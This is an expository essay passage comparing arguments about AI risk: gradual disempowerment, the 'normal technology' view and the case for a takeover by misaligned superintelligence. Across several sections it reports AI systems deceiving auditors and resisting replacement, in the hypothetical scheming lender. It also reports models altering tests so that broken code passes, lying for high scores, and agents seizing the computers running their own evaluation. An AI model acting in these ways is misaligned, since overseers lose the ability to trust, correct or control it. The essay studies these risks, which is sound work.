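Defenders of the gradual-disempowerment argument reply that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't set the taxes. Critics answer that British kings lost their powers to people who wanted those powers and were prepared to fight for them. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, nobody needs to want anyone else's power. The monarchy shows that an office can outlast its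 authority, but it is poor evidence that authority can be lost without anyone noticing.

Sahoo expects elections to continue while representatives approve recommendations that they cannot assess. Voters could still elect a party that promised to switch the systems off, but they might decide against it for the same reason that nobody presses the switch at the bank. So the value of the vote depends partly on whether people keep an acceptable alternative to those systems.

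Another objection is that if AI does what its owners want, people are still in control. That concentration of power could be terrible for everyone else, but humanity as a whole would not have lost its influence. The argument therefore requires the owners to lose control too, which competition might cause. A chief executive who insists on understanding every decision may lose business to one who doesn't, so each owner hands over more control than they would like. Some owners might also accept an arrangement that kept them rich for life and left their grandchildren with nothing. A few owners could agree to stop more easily than millions of workers could, but each would be tempted to break the agreement.

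Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that catastrophe of this kind is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could be better in all these respects, so he thinks refusing to hand over control could itself be a grave mistake.

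Such an AI could also warn people. It might tell the mayor, long before the last loan officer retired, that the town was losing a skill it would struggle to recover. But whether anyone hears the warning depends partly on whom the AI works for, and the bank's adviser works for the bank. A citizen with one cheap model might face a government with thousands of better ones, and an adviser that strictly obeyed the law might refuse to help people who needed to replace the government. Even a clear warning might not be enough, since people have acted slowly on decades of clear warnings about climate change.

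Davidson suggests that people could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge. With an AI takeover, or a coup by people who use AI, it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. This is an advantage of slow problems, but it assumes that people keep the ability to respond while they wait. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic commentary on the argument, accepts that faster disasters could happen first but expects the gradual problem to remain if humanity survives them. Its author knows of no good solution.

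### Small harms and a final shock

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event.

In the decisive case, all the disruption starts from one system that can reach almost every part of society, and nothing effectively limits it as it gains resources. In the accumulative case, many ordinary systems each disrupt some part of society, such as the job market or the news, and the disruptions spread and make one another worse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually too small to matter much but together change the climate.

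Her main example is the scenario "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Plans for a universal basic income have fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into networks through household devices such as mirrors and refrigerators.

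Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation now turn them against one another. AI errors that had seemed minor spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario shows well how problems could combine. A trusted broadcaster could have calmed people during the blackouts, but nobody trusts the broadcasters any more. The scenario is less convincing as an example of small harms causing a collapse. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a society that had become fragile enough, but an attack that cuts off power on three continents would be a disaster in a healthy society too. Judging how much the earlier harms contributed would require estimating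 how much sooner a country with full employment and a trusted press would recover from the same attack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a regional crisis that quickly disrupted economies and daily life everywhere. This helps to explain how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. The scenario ends with a potentially irreversible collapse, but some further cause, such as a nuclear war or the loss of essential skills, would have to prevent recovery.

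Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers should monitor and simulate the interactions and look for early warning signs. That is a reasonable research programme, but under the hypothesis collapse becomes possible beyond some critical threshold, and she leaves locating that threshold to other work. Without at least a rough estimate of it, almost any harm from AI could count as a step towards collapse, and it is hard to see what would count against the hypothesis.

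### Losing influence while everything works

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without any collapse, even while the economy grows every year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. It sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost their influence, and they must also have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. A survey that found people had very little influence in some year would not establish the second condition. The town without loan officers, for example, has not met it if it could train new ones in ten years.

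A collapse could even give people some of their influence back. If the blackouts in Kasirzadeh's scenario also destroyed the AI systems, whoever was left in charge would need people to plant crops and repair the grid. This would be a horrific way to regain bargaining power, and it would fail if nobody remembered how to do the work. Conversely, a society that no longer needed human workers might be very stable, because strikes would not stop it and machines could keep the power on. Evidence that AI is making society more fragile therefore supports Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, but it does not straightforwardly support the claim that people will lose their influence permanently.

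Nearly everyone would call the end of civilisation a catastrophe, but people could reasonably disagree about losing influence while living comfortably under wise and benevolent machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that any assessment involves a judgement about which forms of influence matter. Davidson's case for handing over control is strongest if people could take it back. If they could not, they would have to judge the AI correctly the first time and foresee every later change in what they wanted from it.

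### Opposition

In most of the story so far, people do very little about their loss of influence. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this is the main weakness of both accounts. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he says that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group model only positive feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same, and leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes resistance that slows or reverses it.

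People who lose their jobs may join unions, support new parties or break machines, as the Luddites did in English textile mills in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička expects AI to produce opposing camps of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals". He points to hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and the 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI.

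Jedlička's charge is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of an accumulative catastrophe has a zigzag line, which allows for local recoveries, and she asks how researchers could recognise the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. People in her scenario also resist by objecting to surveillance, and they protest and riot after the blackouts. But their resistance nearly always makes things worse, as when governments respond to the objections with more surveillance, and nobody manages to stop anything. He is right that she needs to argue for this outcome, since protest movements have often won new laws.

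He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolution possible but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. They compare people in the most extreme version of their scenario to "cattle in an industrial farm". If they are right about the security forces, the timing of resistance matters a lot. The screenwriters could strike because studios still needed scripts. Once a studio can do without writers, a strike costs it nothing, for the same reason that the general strike in the tax example loses most of its force. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, but adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

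Opposition also depends on what people believe is coming. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run, in which customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will soon make people powerless could lead them to stop it. He calls the extreme case a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that happens because people expect a technological singularity, such as the arrival of AGI or an intelligence explosion. The change is large enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed. It could come years before the technology and might prevent it from ever arriving.

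This idea is useful, but expectations can also bring about the disempowerment that people fear. If school-leavers believe that AI will soon make all the loans, few will train as loan officers, and the bank will have to automate because it cannot find staff. Companies and governments that expect a powerful technology may also rush to get it before their rivals do. A social singularity would be hard to tell from an ordinary protest movement until afterwards, because Jedlička defines it by how much it changes. He admits that its timing is hard to predict, and that the authorities might suppress an uprising and strengthen the existing order for decades.

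Some people may not want to resist. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with home robots that couldn't speak, and used them for comfort when their mothers were away. Adults who grew up with much more capable companions might defend AI as they would defend a friend. Others might resent a machine that constantly told them what to do. Psychologists use the term "reactance" for this urge to recover a freedom that seems under threat.

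Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because countries differ too much. He suggests that the European Union's labour protections might soften the shock of job losses, and that the Chinese Communist Party could restrict AI. Kasirzadeh's scenario does include rival blocs, but mainly as a source of instability. Differences between countries could help because if even one kept people in charge and prospered, others could copy it. But rivalry could push even that country to automate its army, as with the nuclear warning systems.

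Jedlička does not claim to have shown that people would win. He means his paper to widen the range of futures that researchers consider, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. The unrest might then come too late, or make matters worse. A government that fears riots has a reason to automate its police, which would make later riots less of a threat to it.

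## Why some expect institutions to absorb AI

Kulveit and colleagues assume that institutions will hand work to AI once it becomes cheaper than people. Institutions may be slower to change than that, as hospitals can be when they replace their software. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton develop this doubt into a general view of AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its largest effects to take decades, and think people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

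Narayanan and Kapoor offer the phrase "normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They say that AI is a tool now, that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that people should treat it as one. Someone could accept only some of these claims. A bank manager, for example, could agree that lending software is a tool and should remain one, but still expect the bank to put it in charge of all lending. The prediction also depends partly on people following the prescription, since Narayanan and Kapoor think human choices could still produce radically different futures.

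### From a model to a changed institution

A new technology changes society in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor think a different factor limits the speed of each stage.

Invention can slow when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did in the decades when most neglected neural networks. But Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later stages would still take time.

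AI products arrive slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned games such as chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Tests can also overstate how well a product works. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does little to help a doctor who has not yet noticed the sepsis.

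People then have to learn what a product is good for, and organisations have to change how they work to use it well. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

### A lawyer who passes the exam

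Legal practice is a good test of this account because language models did well on the bar exam early. Jotwell, a law journal, uses legal practice to illustrate the stages. A new model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is a product, and diffusion means persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool. In a talk that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan suggests a different measure for each stage.

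| Stage | In legal practice | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A model passes the bar exam | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Product | A company builds a research tool on the model | Trials with working lawyers | The tool is capable but unreliable |
| Adoption | Lawyers and clients use the tool | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes are costly |
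| Adaptation | Firms, courts and licensing rules change | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and is a much weaker measure of the work clients pay for. Checking whether a model has sorted requests into the right areas of law is easy. Automating legal filings would change the profession far more, but filings are much harder to evaluate because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

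Suppose a research tool writes a sound brief nine times out of ten and invents a precedent the tenth time. A lawyer who doesn't know which brief is bad has to check all ten, so the tool saves much less time than you would expect from a score of 90%. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped write a proposal for measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy.

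Even a reliable AI tool might not lower legal costs. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) identifies three obstacles: licensing rules, the adversarial structure of American law, and the speed at which people can make decisions.

In debt collection lawsuits, licensing rules can make a model's ability irrelevant. More than 70% of defendants lose by default because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York provides a tick-box form, but defendants must decide whether to invoke "laches" (a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay). When the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form, it needed a court's protection from the rules against practising law without a licence, and an appeals court removed that protection in 2025. A chatbot could explain "laches" in seconds, but it is unclear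 whether its provider would be breaking the same rules.

In adversarial work, each side's gains can cancel the other's. If AI lets both parties write twice as many motions, each must read twice as many, and neither is closer to winning. Curl and colleagues compare this to the digitisation of documents, which made searching easier but also gave lawyers far more to demand from each other. One trade association estimated that parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence on these costs is too limited to establish what digitisation caused.

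Curl and colleagues cite a very rough estimate that AI could multiply litigation by two to five, and judges would have to deal with the extra work. They think human judges should keep deciding cases, but acknowledge that this is a value judgement, not an empirical claim. Their evidence suggests that overloaded courts may reduce the role of judges before that question is settled. Some state courts have responded to the large number of debt cases by delegating them to assistants or running "judgeless courtrooms". An institution that relies on human judgement can be slow enough to hold AI back, but it can also give up that judgement when it has too much work.

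### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence alone doesn't give an AI system power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate, because they have better knowledge and tools.

On this account, loss of control requires two steps. Growing capability must give AI systems power, and the systems must then use it against people. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step is very hard to prevent, so they try to ensure that powerful systems have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to prevent those capabilities from giving AI systems power.

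Even if the scheming lender knew exactly how to deceive its auditors, it could not do so without permission to alter the records they read. The bank could also cap daily lending and halt it automatically when defaults rise. Security engineers already use such measures, including "least privilege", which means giving each user or program only the access it needs.

But a capable AI gives the bank a reason to grant it more power. An AI lender that makes excellent loans for five years will seem to deserve a higher cap, and each increase will look sensible. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that firms will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from beginning to end, but they expect the added risk of errors to act as a natural check.

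They also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI. Chess is an exception because it rewards fast calculation so heavily that a human partner can hardly improve on the machine's choices. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters most here, because a system that could talk anyone into anything could acquire permissions nobody meant to give it. They do not count experiments in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity as strong evidence against this last prediction, since people often give to charity willingly.

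### Supervising machines for a living

Limiting what AI systems can do requires someone to set the limits and watch the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that fall between having a person approve every action and trusting the AI completely, such as regular audits, monitors that alert a person when something looks odd, and designs that make actions reversible. They think a reviewer who had to approve every action would either start approving them without checking or lose business to a less careful competitor.

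They expect a growing share of human work to be this kind of control and telling AI systems precisely what to do, which is harder than it sounds. They cite the factory as a precedent, where people once did most of the work by hand and now spend much of their time programming, monitoring and fixing machines.

Radiology offers some support for this view. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points to projections that the profession will grow for decades, even though nobody seems to have identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Radiology is good evidence that replacement can be slower than experts expect, but it doesn't show that the radiologists who remain will spend their time controlling AI.

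### What "speculative" means

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and further research could settle it. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid, YR4, about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to hit or miss, and more measurements resolved the question. They contrast the asteroid with nuclear war, where they think more observation would probably not remove the uncertainty.

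Some people who expect institutions to absorb AI think the risk from misalignment might be zero, because organisations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. A robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone gave it a factory, so it would never become a paperclip maximiser that consumes the Earth.

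This is a good answer to the danger of a machine that follows instructions too literally, although it is less effective against the scheming lender, which passes every test for years. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that developers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and add further safeguards. Whether that is enough depends on whether detection improves as quickly as the ability to deceive.

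A risk can be "speculative" in this sense and still matter. A 2% chance of an asteroid strike was a good reason to keep measuring, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour more research on AI risks. They object to restrictive policies that make sense only if the most alarming assumptions are true, and prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand many kinds of shock.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

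The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) responded that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They declined to answer point by point because they thought the two sides were talking past each other, but the guide covers several of the disagreements.

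**Diffusion will be slow.** The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor studied cautious institutions, while the boldest users will set the pace. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can already consult ChatGPT without asking anyone. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that access is not the same as diffusion, and that surveys of doctors who use AI include those who use it only to transcribe notes. They seem right that the number of users reveals little about how medicine has changed. But the AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and an AI company can use its own models for research even if hospitals are slow to adopt AI.

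The AI Futures Project thinks self-driving cars have taken decades because current AI learns inefficiently from data, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Future systems might learn faster than people. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that obstacles in the outside world would still limit the speed of progress, because a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also wrote in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. In a footnote they concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if such self-improvement happens.

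Some argue that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible because intelligence has many dimensions. The AI Futures Project cites a partly joking paper that uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a person. Size has many dimensions too, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. The group also sees no reason why the limit of forecasting should be the present human level, since forecasters have improved a great deal since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better tools, including AI, make people better forecasters too. This is fair, but a person adds almost nothing to a chess program, so the disagreement is about how many important tasks will turn out to be like chess.

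**Control is enough without alignment.** Narayanan and Kapoor think control without alignment is possible and not particularly hard, though their confidence makes much less sense if they are wrong about superintelligence. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability. For more capable AI, it compares relying on control to using good passwords against a hostile intelligence agency. Spy agencies have excellent security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal.

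**Narayanan and Kapoor put speculative risks in a separate category.** There are strong objections to this category. As with AI risk, forecasters disagree widely about the risk of nuclear war, and a single unknown fact, such as a leader's secret plan, could settle the question. Some of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor take most seriously, such as a loss of social trust, are just as hard to assign a probability. The AI Futures Project adds that in early 2020 many people dismissed the prospect of a COVID pandemic because it rested on unproven assumptions. However, Narayanan and Kapoor do not say that policymakers should treat an uncertain risk as zero.

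Narayanan and Kapoor say that planning for whatever follows the world they describe would be as futile as trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They don't say when that later period would begin. The AI Futures Project argues that even a crisis 50 or 100 years away deserves some preparation now, and cites antibiotic resistance as a problem that earlier generations should have addressed.

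The AI Futures Project also criticises the essay for leaving out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor exclude because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. This is a large omission because two states that automate their nuclear warning systems are institutions under competitive pressure, and neither can wait decades to see how the other's system performs.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce their thesis to the idea that a long causal chain connects what AI can do to how it affects society. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so there are many points at which to intervene. They call this "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. But it is not quite a tautology, because a company that uses an unreleased model to write code and run experiments is developing and deploying AI at the same time. If a takeover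 began there, most of those chances to intervene would come too late.

The guide also separates their economic argument from their safety argument. Someone could believe that offices will change slowly and still doubt that people can control a deceptive system, or the reverse.

### What competition rewards

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive people out of institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor are also interested in institutions, but they expect market forces to keep people in control, because they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

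Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and has the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose car killed someone in 2018, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped to cause these outcomes. Four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample, but the mechanism is plausible because a crash is easy to see and blame on the company.

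Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused any particular harm. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations in their feeds, and regulators were slow to act. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The obedient lender looks more like social media, because a town can decline for many reasons and there is no crash to investigate.

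Which side is right depends on whether human checkers save the bank more than they cost. Suppose the lending system approves 1,000 loans a day, 2% of them are mistakes, and each mistake costs the bank $5,000, for a total loss of $100,000 a day. Checkers who catch half the mistakes save $50,000 a day. If they cost $20,000 a day, a bank that employs them does better than a competitor that doesn't. If the system improves until only 0.2% of its loans are mistakes, the same checkers save $5,000 a day and still cost $20,000, so competition favours the bank that dismisses them.

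Competition gives a bank reason to keep people in control of its lending AI only while they catch costly errors more cheaply than the alternatives, which may include another AI. It also favors only control that serves the bank. If the AI wrongly refuses a loan to a baker who would have repaid it, she and her town bear most of the loss, and the bank may never learn of the mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose regulation to address harms of this kind. They cite the American meatpacking, mining and steamboat industries, where firms competed by neglecting safety until the law made them bear the costs. Regulation could also work for the bank, if regulators understand lending well enough to recognise when a loan has been wrongly refused. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI may weaken regulators and voters as well as loan officers.

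The two sides also disagree about how much work will remain for people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, including tasks that don't exist today, while the gradual-disempowerment argument assumes that AI will eventually do those tasks better or more cheaply too. Narayanan and Kapoor still take inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press very seriously. They say their shift in focus to these harms roughly matches Kasirzadeh's shift from decisive to accumulative risk, but that they worry less about attackers and more about the current path of capitalism. They also think these harms are unlikely to be existential.

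Both sides could be right about different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor choose not to look beyond a world where AI still needs a lot of supervision, while the gradual-disempowerment argument is strongest once AI needs very little. If so, slow diffusion would give people decades to pass laws that reserve some decisions for humans. These laws would be easier to pass while firms still had their own reasons to employ the people who make those decisions.

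## The case for a takeover by misaligned superintelligence

Slow diffusion gives people time only if the dangerous systems are ones that firms adopt slowly. Takeover arguments are mainly about systems that plan better than the people who supervise them, and these could become dangerous inside the companies that develop them. Without any story, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that make and carry out plans, and that far exceed people at work that brings power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.
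2. Training will leave some of these systems with goals that people don't want, and developers will fail to notice or fix this.
3. For most such goals, gaining power over people is a useful step.
4. People will use the systems anyway, even after warnings.
5. The systems will have enough of an advantage to defeat everyone who opposes them, and to stay in control.

None of these premises depends on AI hating people, on robots, or on a particular date. The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses support the second and third premises, but most of the argument needs separate support.

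### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. In Nick Bostrom's version, which Carlsmith quotes, a system could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. Carlsmith's example is suicide chess, in which each player tries to lose. Greater intelligence would make a program better at losing, but it wouldn't lead the program to conclude that it ought to win, or give up chess and help the poor.

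High intelligence doesn't in principle guarantee good goals, although some people expect a clever enough machine to work out what is right and then do it. That principle is little help in predicting which goals real systems will have. A brilliant surgeon could want to hurt patients, but the way medical schools select students makes that less likely. Carlsmith accepts that intelligence and certain goals could be strongly correlated in practice.

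Some classic arguments use a stronger version. They treat an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival, as Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein explain in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025). But developers try to give AIs particular goals, so anyone who uses the stronger version has to explain why those efforts would fail.

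Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some things are useful for almost any final goal. They include acquiring resources, becoming more capable, deceiving opponents and continuing to exist. The scheming lender, for example, avoids being replaced even though it has no survival instinct.

How much power is useful to an AI system depends on its goal. A system whose only goal is to finish today's loan applications has little use for next year's electricity, and one that would probably lose a fight may do better by cooperating. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's claims in 2024 and, according to AI Frontiers, found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought that calling catastrophe the default was a vast overstatement. The thesis is most worrying for systems that have goals extending far into the future and a realistic chance of seizing power successfully.

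### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser. In the version Salib and Goldstein retell, someone asks a very powerful AI for exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes them but can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, so it keeps recounting and eventually converts the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips.

Suppose the AI gives success a value of 1, and its first count has a 1% chance of being wrong. If each recount cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was, the first recount is worth 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. The gains never reach zero, so a system that has no other goal always has a reason to count again. If each recount also carried a penalty of 0.001, the AI would stop after the first.

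The example shows that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, and that a disaster requires neither malice nor a malfunction. But the outcome depends on assuming that the AI has one goal that nothing else can outweigh, and that it is powerful enough to take planets apart. Because these are assumptions, the thought experiment can't be evidence that anyone will build such a system. Adding a penalty for recounting was easy here because the arithmetic includes only one goal. The example can't show whether developers could reliably do something similar when training a real system.

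### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith tried to estimate how likely all the necessary premises are to be true together. He considered APS systems, which have *advanced* capability, make *plans* and are *strategically* aware. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, and strategic awareness means understanding fairly accurately what gaining or losing power would do for them. He asked what would happen by 2070 and gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

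| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, such as $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
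| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to about 5% when he published the report in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The third premise is that building a safe system will be much harder than building an unsafe one that still sells. This could be true even if developers are able to build a safe system. Carlsmith gave the premise a probability of only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. A system could pass the tests by pretending to have better goals than it does, but he considered this a fairly specific behaviour, since the system would have to care about being deployed and avoid detection.

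For the fourth premise, he expected people to get warnings from smaller failures first, so a trillion dollars of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas by his estimate, would mean that they hadn't responded well enough. The fifth premise is that humans lose all power. He thought it more likely than not that people would prevent this, even after that much damage.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reworks the premises and lists misalignment and power-seeking as separate claims. This separation helps because a chatbot that flatters users who want honest advice is misaligned but shows no clear sign of seeking power. A takeover argument therefore needs more than evidence that AI systems often have the wrong goals.

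Carlsmith called his numbers subjective and unstable. He also had doubts about his conclusion because it felt like "a very specific way things could go", and because most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI. But he thought the true figure might be a percentage point or two higher, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. Multiplying a chain of guesses has its own problems, but the table makes it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who now regards the first two premises as certain, and accepts the other four figures, gets about 10%. Someone who thinks developers will easily produce safe systems can put 5% in the third row and get well under 1%.

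### What training produces

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would put much higher numbers in the table. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he predicts that if anyone builds a superintelligence, "literally everybody on the planet" will most likely die.

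One of the book's main premises is that developers grow AI more than they build it. A modern AI model is an enormous collection of numbers, which Soares compares to trillions of knobs. An automatic process adjusts them repeatedly in response to data until the model can hold a conversation. Developers understand this process, but they don't fully understand how the resulting model works. When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code, but if an AI model threatens a reporter, there is no such line to correct.

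This is why developers can't simply write a goal into a model or check which goal it has, but it doesn't mean the goal will be bad. Dog breeders produced mostly friendly dogs without knowing anything about genes. The comparison may not hold for a capable AI, though, because unlike a dog it might understand what it is being selected for.

Salib and Goldstein are more optimistic about language models. Since these models learn mainly by imitating people, their goals should roughly resemble human goals, and in conversation they do. The models have also become excellent at reasoning without turning into maximisers of anything. According to AI Frontiers, it is hard to imagine Claude or GPT-5 consuming the world while obsessively recounting paperclips.

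That is a strong objection to treating an AI's goals as a random draw, but it depends on how developers train the models. Salib and Goldstein point out that newer models go through a second phase, in which training rewards long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains that the model attempts a task hundreds of times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces every route that led to a right one. Suppose that out of 200 attempts at a programming task, ten solve the problem and five alter the test so that a broken program passes. All fifteen pass the check, so training makes the model more likely to cheat as well as to solve the problem.

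Paul Christiano, who co-invented the technique that made chatbots such as ChatGPT practical, thinks that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will lie and manipulate people to get them. Developers can penalise the cheating they catch, but he says that models sometimes respond by learning to cheat more cleverly. He considers the known remedies promising but partial. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, introduces the three lectures in which Christiano set out his case that November.

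Wanting a high score is still very different from wanting to rule the world. Christiano sees a link between the two in the hack of the company Hugging Face, where AI agents took over the computers that were running their own test. He concedes that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, points out that a system could get its score and lose interest. It could also hold back because of the risks, or people could notice in time. Cheating would lead to a takeover only if a system cared about keeping its reward secure for a long time and saw people as the main threat to it. There is much better evidence that systems cheat than that they would meet either of these conditions.

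Salib and Goldstein also doubt that human-like goals would be enough to make AI safe, since humans start wars. People and AI systems could come into conflict over scarce resources, and whether they fight could depend on what each expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems some legal rights, such as the right to hold property and make contracts, so that the systems have more to gain from peace. This could backfire, because property is one of the resources that a power-seeking system would want.

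### Whether people could stop it

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will become more capable but deny that capability has to bring power. Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about the popular analogy that a superintelligence would control the fate of humans just as humans, being more intelligent, control the fate of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

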